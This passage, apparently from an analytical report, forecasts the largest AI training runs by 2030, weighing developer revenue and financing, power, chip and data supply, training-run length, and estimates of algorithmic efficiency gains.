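| $43 billion | $430 billion | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| $116 billion | $1.2 trillion | 2.3x | 2.8x |
| $140 billion | $1.4 trillion | 2.4x | 2.9x |

None of these growth rates is extraordinary by recent standards. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the companies' combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Growth in 2025 and 2026 was well above the 3x a year that Epoch AI used in *AI in 2030* to argue that revenue could justify its $200 billion cluster. The combined figure is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

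Revenue growth this fast is hard to sustain from a much larger base. You and Bye point out that revenue growing 3x a year would match the size of the current world economy in about six years, so growth must slow or AI must transform the economy before then. They suggest that the 2026 surge may reflect coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness, as ChatGPT did earlier. If so, growth could fade until AI can do another large category of work.

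The latest figures are mixed. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Four more quarters at that pace would multiply revenue by 4.6, although it had grown much faster in the quarter before. After an operating profit in the second quarter, the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which was small relative to its revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and nearly 20% below an internal target. Hindustan Times attributes the slowdown largely to a weak reception for GPT-6.2. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, but OpenAI can hardly afford a long pause in revenue growth.

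OpenAI and Anthropic have already committed to much more compute than they can afford at today's revenue. OpenAI has around $750 billion of commitments through the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, they would cost nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. Anthropic spent close to 60% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. If OpenAI spent the same proportion, it would need more than $300 billion in annual revenue to meet its commitments.

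Anthropic's commitments are even larger, at $895.4 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic also needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. The companies' contracts therefore imply revenue consistent with the first two rows of the table, but far below the $1.2 trillion or more in the last two.

### Whether investors will keep paying

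Anthropic's financing of its chips and data centres is the best evidence that investors will keep paying. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. Epoch AI traced nearly that much debt raised for it, with about $15.2 billion going to five data-centre projects and $34.5 billion to a separate company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Investors in that company paid for the equipment up front, and Anthropic's lease payments repay them.

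The interest rates show how much of investors' confidence was in Anthropic itself. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits from the deployment, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. The main part of that debt pays 5.75%. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without Broadcom's support. They also agreed to be repaid after the other lenders, so the 2.75-percentage-point gap overstates the value of the guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

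That conclusion is reasonable for sums of this size, but it's a weaker guide to 2030. Most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's or Google's credit as well as Anthropic's. A collapse in demand for AI could hurt Anthropic, the guarantors and the resale value of the chips all at once, so the lenders' protection would be least reliable when Anthropic was most likely to default. The equipment for a $43 billion run would also cost almost ten times as much as this financing, and the equipment for a $140 billion run more than 30 times as much.

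Shareholders have also been willing to pay, though nervously. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest public share offering ever, enough to build about two gigawatts of data centres at the typical price above. The shares soon fell below the offer price, but by early December they had recovered to 45% above it.

Other AI shares had fallen sharply that autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* blamed fears that AI would earn less than investors had hoped and that companies would cut investment as a result. OpenAI had sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but is now trying to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors are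 still offering large sums, but revenue now matters more to them.

A fall in share prices would take time to affect the largest training runs, because companies order equipment years ahead. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that existing spending plans were consistent with the trend until at least 2028. After that, a $17 billion run looks affordable with fairly modest revenue growth, and a $43 billion run is plausible if revenue roughly doubles each year. The 7e29 FLOP projection assumes a $116 billion run, which would probably require a single developer to earn more than $1 trillion a year, well over ten times what any developer earns now. On affordability alone, a run of 1e29 to 2.6e29 FLOP is therefore more likely at the start of 2030, which is at or below the bottom of the range projected from the compute trend.

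If investors became unwilling to fund more expensive runs, compute would still grow, but more slowly. Suppose run costs rise 2.5x a year until the start of 2028, reaching about $5 billion, and then stop rising. If chips kept improving 1.49x a year, the largest run at the start of 2030 would be about 3e28 FLOP, 60 times the largest run in mid-2025.

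## Checking power, chips, data and training time

Besides money, a training run of 1e29 to 2.6e29 FLOP requires chips, electricity, data and time. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated how large a run each of these four would allow by 2030 and concluded that 2e29 FLOP was likely to be feasible. Enough has happened since then to check several of the study's assumptions.

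### The 2024 estimate

For power and chips, the study multiplied four quantities:

largest run = total supply × share available to one run × FLOP per second from each unit of supply × length of the run

Data and latency (the delay in passing signals between chips) needed separate calculations. The table gives 80% intervals, with hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

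| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

An H100 and its share of the servers, networking and cooling draw about 1,700 watts, so the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. The largest US power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

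US data centres could draw about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030, and other uses would take 60 GW. If the best-supplied company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get 8 GW, which is barely enough for 2e29 FLOP.

The bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Silicon was not a bottleneck, because Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. The study assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year. Its median projection was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need 16 million to 20 million.

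The data limit depends on how much text suits a model of a given size. A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model, is 20 tokens per parameter. Since training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a dataset of *D* tokens supports a run of 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3*D*² FLOP. The 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web would therefore support about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how many text tokens an image or a second of video is equivalent to. The study's range of 2 to 290 tokens is a large part of why the data interval is so wide.

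Latency sets a minimum training time because a model learns from one batch of data at a time, and each batch has to pass through every layer in order. However many chips the developer owns, a run takes at least the delay per layer × the number of layers × the number of batches. Larger batches help up to a critical size, beyond which adding more data brings little benefit. The study started from batches of 60 million tokens. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites newer research suggesting a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion. Latency therefore looks even less likely to matter by 2030 than it did in 2024.

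Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. On a logarithmic scale, 2e29 FLOP is the middle of the range that power across linked sites would allow. Growth of 4x a year from the largest training runs of 2024 also leads to 2e29 FLOP, so the study found that the existing trend could just about continue.

The running example's lower endpoint, 2.6e29 FLOP, is 1.3 times the study's figure, and its upper endpoint, 7e29 FLOP, is 3.5 times that figure. On the study's assumptions, runs of these sizes would need about 8 GW and 20 GW of power. The central estimate of supply is also about 8 GW, and 20 GW is two and a half times as large but still within that estimate's interval. Both runs finish at the start of 2030, so if they take six months, they need working chips by mid-2029.

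### What the runs would need

The table gives a new calculation based on newer figures, assuming six months of training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. For power, it uses the ratio of computing capacity to power planned for Meta's Hyperion data centre (3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.63 GW) and assumes that energy efficiency improves 40% a year from January 2028 to mid-2029.

| Largest run at the start of 2030 | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
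|---|---|---|
| 1e29 FLOP | 8 million | 2 GW |
| 2.6e29 FLOP | 21 million | 5.5 GW |
| 7e29 FLOP | 55 million | 15 GW |

A 100-day run would need about 1.8 times as much of both.

These results fit the forecast in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Epoch AI explains that the forecasters divided growth in training compute, 4 to 5x a year, by expected gains in energy efficiency and run length. The power needed for the largest run then grows 2.2 to 2.9x a year, from just over 100 MW in 2025 to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. They forecast demand but did not model in detail whether utilities could meet it.

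### Power and construction

According to Epoch AI, Colossus II has the most computing power of any data centre, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The smallest run in the table needs five times that, and the largest needs 37 times. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana draws slightly more electricity than Colossus II, about 1.04 GW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The largest planned site on that list is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 GW in 2028.

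Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, though errors in the estimates mean the rate could be anywhere from 2.3x to 5.1x. No site is likely to be much larger than Colossus II until the second half of 2027, when a group of bigger ones should start to open. If the largest site's capacity then grew 3.3x a year from Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028, it would reach 22 million by mid-2029, which is barely enough for the 2.6e29 FLOP run even if the owner used the whole site for it.

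A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI measures this from the first visible land clearing to the first full gigawatt, which excludes buying the land and getting most of the permits. To have a site ready by mid-2029, builders would have to break ground by about mid-2027, and a multi-gigawatt campus could take longer. By the end of 2027, satellite images should therefore give a fairly good idea of whether one campus can host a run of this size.

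Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. In the US, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025) treats electricity as the tightest limit on US computing capacity. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that PJM, the largest US grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand. But the article describes delivering electricity to the right place as a more basic problem than generating it. That fits the 2024 study, in which gas and solar plants took under two years to build and new transmission lines took about ten.

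The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the present amount, with AI responsible for three quarters of the increase. AI's share of the increase averages a little over 40 GW across the year, and the 7e29 FLOP run alone would draw about a third as much. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency warns of delays in grid connections and says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support. It does not expect companies to build all of them.

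Local opposition is another obstacle. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states in November 2026. A company that loses one of these votes can build elsewhere, so the votes hardly change national supply. They matter more for the largest campuses, because few places can provide several gigawatts and a developer that changes sites can lose years of work on permits.

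But AI's total power capacity has grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. The study expected AI to have 30 GW in the US by 2030. AI had already reached that level worldwide in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Epoch AI now considers more than 50 GW plausible in the US alone by 2030. If one run could use 26% of 50 GW, the same share as in the study, it would have 13 GW. That is comfortably more than the 2.6e29 FLOP run needs, but somewhat less than the 7e29 run needs. Power constraints may still delay runs of 1e29 to 2.6e29 FLOP, but they now seem less likely to make them impossible.

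Data centres could get more electricity by using it flexibly. Utilities build grids for a few hours of peak demand, so there is spare capacity most of the time. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke study which found that US grids could take roughly 100 GW of new data centres without upgrades if those centres cut their use 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. This would hardly delay a training run. But the spare capacity is spread over many regions, so a developer would have to link distant sites to use it for one large run.

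### Chips, memory and packaging

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year. The 2024 study assumed that production would grow 1.3 to 2x a year and that each chip would get 1.44 times faster, which together give 1.9 to 2.9x, so actual growth is in the upper half of that range. Growth has slowed from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

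Memory and packaging, the bottlenecks of 2024, are still in short supply, and the IEA lists both among the limits on data-centre growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips also still exceeds supply. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. So far the shortages seem to have affected prices and who gets the chips more than total output.

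Shortages could worsen once AI chips take up most of TSMC's advanced production lines. Until then, TSMC can shift capacity to AI from phones and other products. After that, growth would depend on new factories, which Epoch AI estimates take four to five years to plan and build. A commenter on the 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* expects factory capacity to become a problem around 2028.

### Text and synthetic data

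At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2.6e29 FLOP would need 930 trillion tokens and one of 7e29 about 1,500 trillion. The web has 500 trillion tokens, but much of that is junk. The filtering used to build FineWeb, a well-known dataset, removed about 85% of the source text. Filtering the whole web as strictly would leave 75 trillion tokens. Developers report using datasets of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

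Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments in which five passes over a dataset worked almost as well as one pass over five times as much text, and up to 15 passes remained somewhat useful. Fifteen passes over 75 trillion tokens come to about 1,100 trillion, just enough for the smaller run.

According to the essay, sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need more text. It suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters. At that ratio, the 2.6e29 FLOP run would need about 3,200 trillion tokens, or more than 40 passes over the filtered web. A developer could choose a less sparse model but would lose some efficiency.

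Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, could fill the gap. It works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A program can run a model's code or check its maths, and keep only the attempts that pass. Epoch AI estimated that generating good enough synthetic data for a run might use as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. It called this speculative and left synthetic data out of its 2e29 figure. One danger is model collapse, in which a model trained too heavily on AI output stagnates or gets worse.

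Reinforcement learning needs less human text because the model generates its own attempts. But if reinforcement learning took half of a run's compute, the run would need only about 30% less text, since compute rises with the square of the data. A developer short of text could still run the chips, unlike one short of electricity, but the same amount of compute would improve the model less.

### Runs are outgrowing the supply of chips

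Training compute for frontier models grows 5x a year, while the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5x, so the largest run's share of new capacity doubles every year. If the largest run used 3% of one year's new capacity, the largest run five years later would use 96%, leaving almost nothing for other developers or for serving customers.

The actual share is still smaller than 3%. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so they added around 13 million that year. If annual additions grew 2.5x, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips equal roughly 250,000 H100s, or 0.75% of the 2026 additions. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 20% in 2031 and reach 96% in 2033.

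On this arithmetic, chip supply would not rule out either end of the running example. If new capacity kept growing 2.5x a year, it would exceed 500 million H100-equivalents in 2029, and a 7e29 FLOP run would need 55 million, or about 11% of it. But chip performance per dollar improves only 1.49x a year, so growth of 2.5x requires total spending on chips to rise about 1.7x a year. AI companies also need the same chips to serve customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's page, finds that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

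*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or 2.5x a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4 to 5x a year. Developers made up some of the difference by training for longer.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. If a developer has a fixed release date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. Suppose the two together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *L* years then produces a result proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving 3x a year and chips 1.35x, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

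Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that optimum is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs would reach the optimal length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This isn't a hard limit, partly because a developer can add new chips during a run.

Once runs stop getting longer, growth of 5x a year falls to about 3.6x unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates a somewhat larger drop, from 4.8x to 3.2x, by estimating how much compute past models would have used if every run had lasted one year. If the slowdown came in May 2027, the running example's endpoints would fall by a factor of 2.4, to 1.1e29 and 2.9e29 FLOP, close to the range that looked affordable.

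GPT-6 Astra's training run lasted 90 to 120 days, no longer than GPT-4's, so OpenAI may already have stopped lengthening its runs. Extending them to the 8.6-month optimum could still multiply training compute by two or three, but only once.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* makes a simple extrapolation from the growth between GPT-4's chips in 2022 and the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Over that period, the computing power of frontier training systems rises about 3.55x a year and their cost about 2.35x a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which would be unaffordable, according to the essay, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. If spending stayed flat, compute would rise only about 1.4x a year, and it would take another 22 years to repeat the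 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028.

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once. They fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each step takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A data centre takes one to two years, and one that needs its own power plant takes two to three. Epoch estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers moved compute from other work to training.

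The evidence since then is mixed. Spending has not slowed. OpenAI expected to triple its compute budget in 2026, which is faster than the 2.2x a year in Epoch AI's analysis. But GPT-6 Astra came later than the trend implied, and there will probably be no data center much larger than Colossus II until late 2027. Both are consistent with longer waits, but neither is strong evidence on its own.

Distributed training is a good way to deal with a shortage of power in any one place, though it doesn't relieve a shortage of chips or money. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 US sites linked by a 4,800 km fibre network. Each site would process part of every batch, and the sites would then exchange results before updating the model. With about five seconds of computation per batch and a quarter of a second for the exchange, training would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost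 around $410 million, compared with some $240 billion for buildings and servers. Nvidia has tested the approach with a much smaller model, split between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft and Google are building interconnected gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Faster construction could shorten the waits. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical for a data centre of that scale. But the 2.1-year figure for gigawatt sites already includes sites from some of the industry's fastest builders, and chip factory construction is much harder to speed up.

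Better and cheaper chips would make a slowdown milder but wouldn't prevent it. Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* noted that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink if demand weakened, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. That cut would happen only once, and the author replied that it would save less than three years out of the 22. One commenter also expected chip production to keep growing about 1.3x a year and chip performance 1.2x, which combine to 1.56x a year.

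These replies disagree mostly about how fast training compute would grow once AI spending stops rising quickly. Few dispute that growth of 5x a year must then end. A tenfold increase in training compute takes 1.4 years at 5x a year. It would take 2.5 years if training runs grew only as fast as new chip capacity does now, and five to seven years at 1.4x to 1.56x a year.

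## Counting gains from better algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer FLOP, so models can keep improving even if training runs grow more slowly. If a result took 100 units of compute last year and takes 33 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and 33 units now equal about 100 units of effective compute, measured against last year's algorithms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a new algorithm's gain over an old one as *f*(*C*) if training with the new one on *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old one on *C* FLOP. Forecasters usually treat *f* as a constant, which means assuming that a threefold gain at one scale of training run is threefold at every scale. The gain also depends on how performance is measured. For example, an algorithm might cut the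 compute needed to reach a given loss by two thirds but the compute needed to reach a given test score by only half.

"Algorithm" is a loose word here because most estimates compare whole training recipes, including the data. For this reason, Anson Ho's Epoch AI newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

### How researchers measure the rate

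The figure of about 3x a year that many forecasts use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. To add time, they replaced *N* and *D* with effective quantities that grow as methods improve:

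*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year of publication and *Y*₀ is a base year. Because training compute is about 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the combined rate *a* + *b*, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(*a* + *b*) years.

Ho and colleagues fitted this model to the results of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two long-established text collections. The compute requirement halved about every 8 months, or 2.8x a year, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Extrapolating the central rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of 22,000x, but Ho and colleagues note that they never directly observed a gain that large.

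Larger runs and better methods tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate with a regression. The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. In the newsletter, Ho accepts that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data gave a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

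Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training old and new designs to the same level of performance and comparing the compute used. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, works much like this. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup.

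The contest measures time rather than FLOP, so part of the gain comes from code that runs faster on those particular chips. A trick that helps a two-minute run may also not help a six-month one. But some tricks do carry over. Developers have trained frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 with the Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model's weights that came out of the speedrun.

A cheaper method is to compare released models that perform about equally well, but this can give absurd results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year.

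### Why newer estimates disagree

The estimates Epoch AI collected have central values from 3x to 20x a year. Ho's own guess, which includes improvements made after pretraining, is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. He also gives a good reason to doubt such a high rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so 10x a year would make it about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suggests two explanations for high measured rates: better data, and algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

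Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. They extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, and put the ratio there at several hundred.

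With other improvements included, the total gain accounted for from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data make up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, the estimated total is less than 100x.

These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would greatly change the total, so the finding that gains grow with scale is more reliable than the exact 3,360x figure.

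Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses numbers from an earlier version of the study to estimate how fast efficiency would have grown if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which is 1.9x a year instead of 3.3x. Even this slower growth comes almost entirely from the Transformer.

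Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress remains after subtracting compute. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models with different combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0x gain on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and newer recipes gave 3.7x. With both, efficiency improved 1.57x a year.

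That rate is probably too low for frontier models. The experiments were 50 million times smaller than the 5e26 FLOP run, and they left out synthetic data and material written by experts. Patel and Han add that many recipe changes mattered mainly because they kept very large runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show. The advantage of better data over better recipes may also shrink with scale, since large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

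A real training run gives a similar result. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The essay suggests dividing the 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from better use of the chips and 8x from data. This split is a rough guess, but if the hardware figure is about right, the other three factors together account for a 100-fold saving over seven years, or 1.9x a year.

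### Which gains can happen again

A forecast needs to separate improvements that researchers can keep making from those that happen only once. In the table, the figures for architecture, optimisers and balance come from Gundlach and colleagues, and the data figure comes from Patel and Han. The chip-tuning figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, and the reasoning figure is an estimate listed in Epoch AI's newsletter.

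| Source of gain | Size | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 352x from LSTM to early Transformer, at 2023 scale | Only if researchers find another design as good |
| Optimiser and other small changes | Mostly under 2x each | Yes, in small steps |
| Balance of model size and data | 3.7x at 2023 scale | No |
| Data quality | 12x from 2019 to 2025, in small models | Filtering will run out, but new or synthetic data may help |
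| Tuning code to particular chips | Perhaps 20x over a crude first version | Yes, on new hardware, but always up to a ceiling |
| Reasoning after pretraining | About 10x on some tests | The switch happened once, but developers can extend the training |

Balancing model size against training data gave a one-time gain. An influential 2020 scaling law had led developers to make models too large for the amount of data they used, and the Chinchilla study corrected this mistake in 2022. Gains from chip tuning are also limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

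Data filtering has a limit too. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep selecting from it indefinitely. Forethought cites research suggesting that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

The outlook for gains after pretraining is less clear. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning, which looks like more than a single jump. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Reinforcement learning seems to have used about a third of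 Grok 4's training compute, so the compute spent on it can't keep growing faster than the total for much longer.

### How forecasts count too much

The 3x rate from Ho and colleagues already includes gains from better data, because their method can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better. A forecaster who multiplies this rate by a separate allowance for data quality counts those gains twice.

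Even separately measured gains don't simply multiply. Patel and Han's gains of 12.0x and 3.7x have a product of 44x, but the joint rate of 1.57x a year comes to only about 15x over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they combined several design changes. The product of the individual gains was 21.7x, but the combined gain was 7.9x.

Gains in hardware utilisation can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives the example of a developer whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, until its engineers get it back to 60%. The engineers might reasonably call this a 1.5x improvement, but if the forecast already assumes 60% utilisation on the larger cluster, the improvement is already included in the growth in compute.

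Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a gain of more than 30x only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but it does less to help a developer train a model better than any that exists.

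Gains that depend on scale cause a subtler error. Suppose developers adopt a mixture-of-experts Transformer, a kind of sparse model, and then change only the size of their training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency relative to the LSTM would keep rising 63% a year, purely because compute is growing, while efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x. Forethought cites studies that put the mixture-of-experts gain higher and find that it also grows with scale, which makes the choice of baseline more important.

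A forecast should use a current model as its baseline. A scaling law fitted to modern Transformers already includes their advantage at large scale, so a forecaster who uses one to convert compute into loss shouldn't also add the 63%. If a lack of money or electricity limits the largest training runs, the measured gain from algorithms will probably slow too.

Changes after pretraining need a separate allowance, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that writing out intermediate reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If a forecaster multiplied effective compute by ten to account for reasoning, a scaling law would predict a drop in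 loss that doesn't happen. Estimates based on benchmarks, however, already include some of the gains from reasoning, so a further allowance would count those gains twice.

### The running example in effective compute

If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year, they multiply it by 3^4.5, or about 140, between mid-2025 and the start of 2030. Over the same period, training compute grows 512-fold at 4x a year and 1,400-fold at 5x. Together, these gains increase effective compute 72,000-fold to 200,000-fold, or about five orders of magnitude. A run of 7e29 FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to a run of about 1e32 FLOP using mid-2025 methods.

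The table repeats the calculation with other rates and includes the 1e29 FLOP run that looked easier to afford. The last three columns show the total increase since mid-2025, in orders of magnitude.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Factor over 4.5 years | With a 1e29 FLOP run | With a 2.6e29 FLOP run | With a 7e29 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x (small retraining experiments) | 7.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
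| 2.1x (extrapolated from scaling experiments) | 28 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 3x (the usual assumption) | 140 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 10x (Ho's guess, including later training) | 32,000 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

The 2.1x rate is a sensible low case for pretraining. With a 2.6e29 FLOP run, it gives about a 14,000-fold increase, or four orders of magnitude instead of five. Moving from 3x to 2.1x lowers the 2030 total by a factor of five, as much as losing one year of growth in training compute. The 10x row isn't directly comparable because it includes gains that don't reduce loss. Four and a half more years at that rate would also require many more improvements as large as the switch to reasoning.

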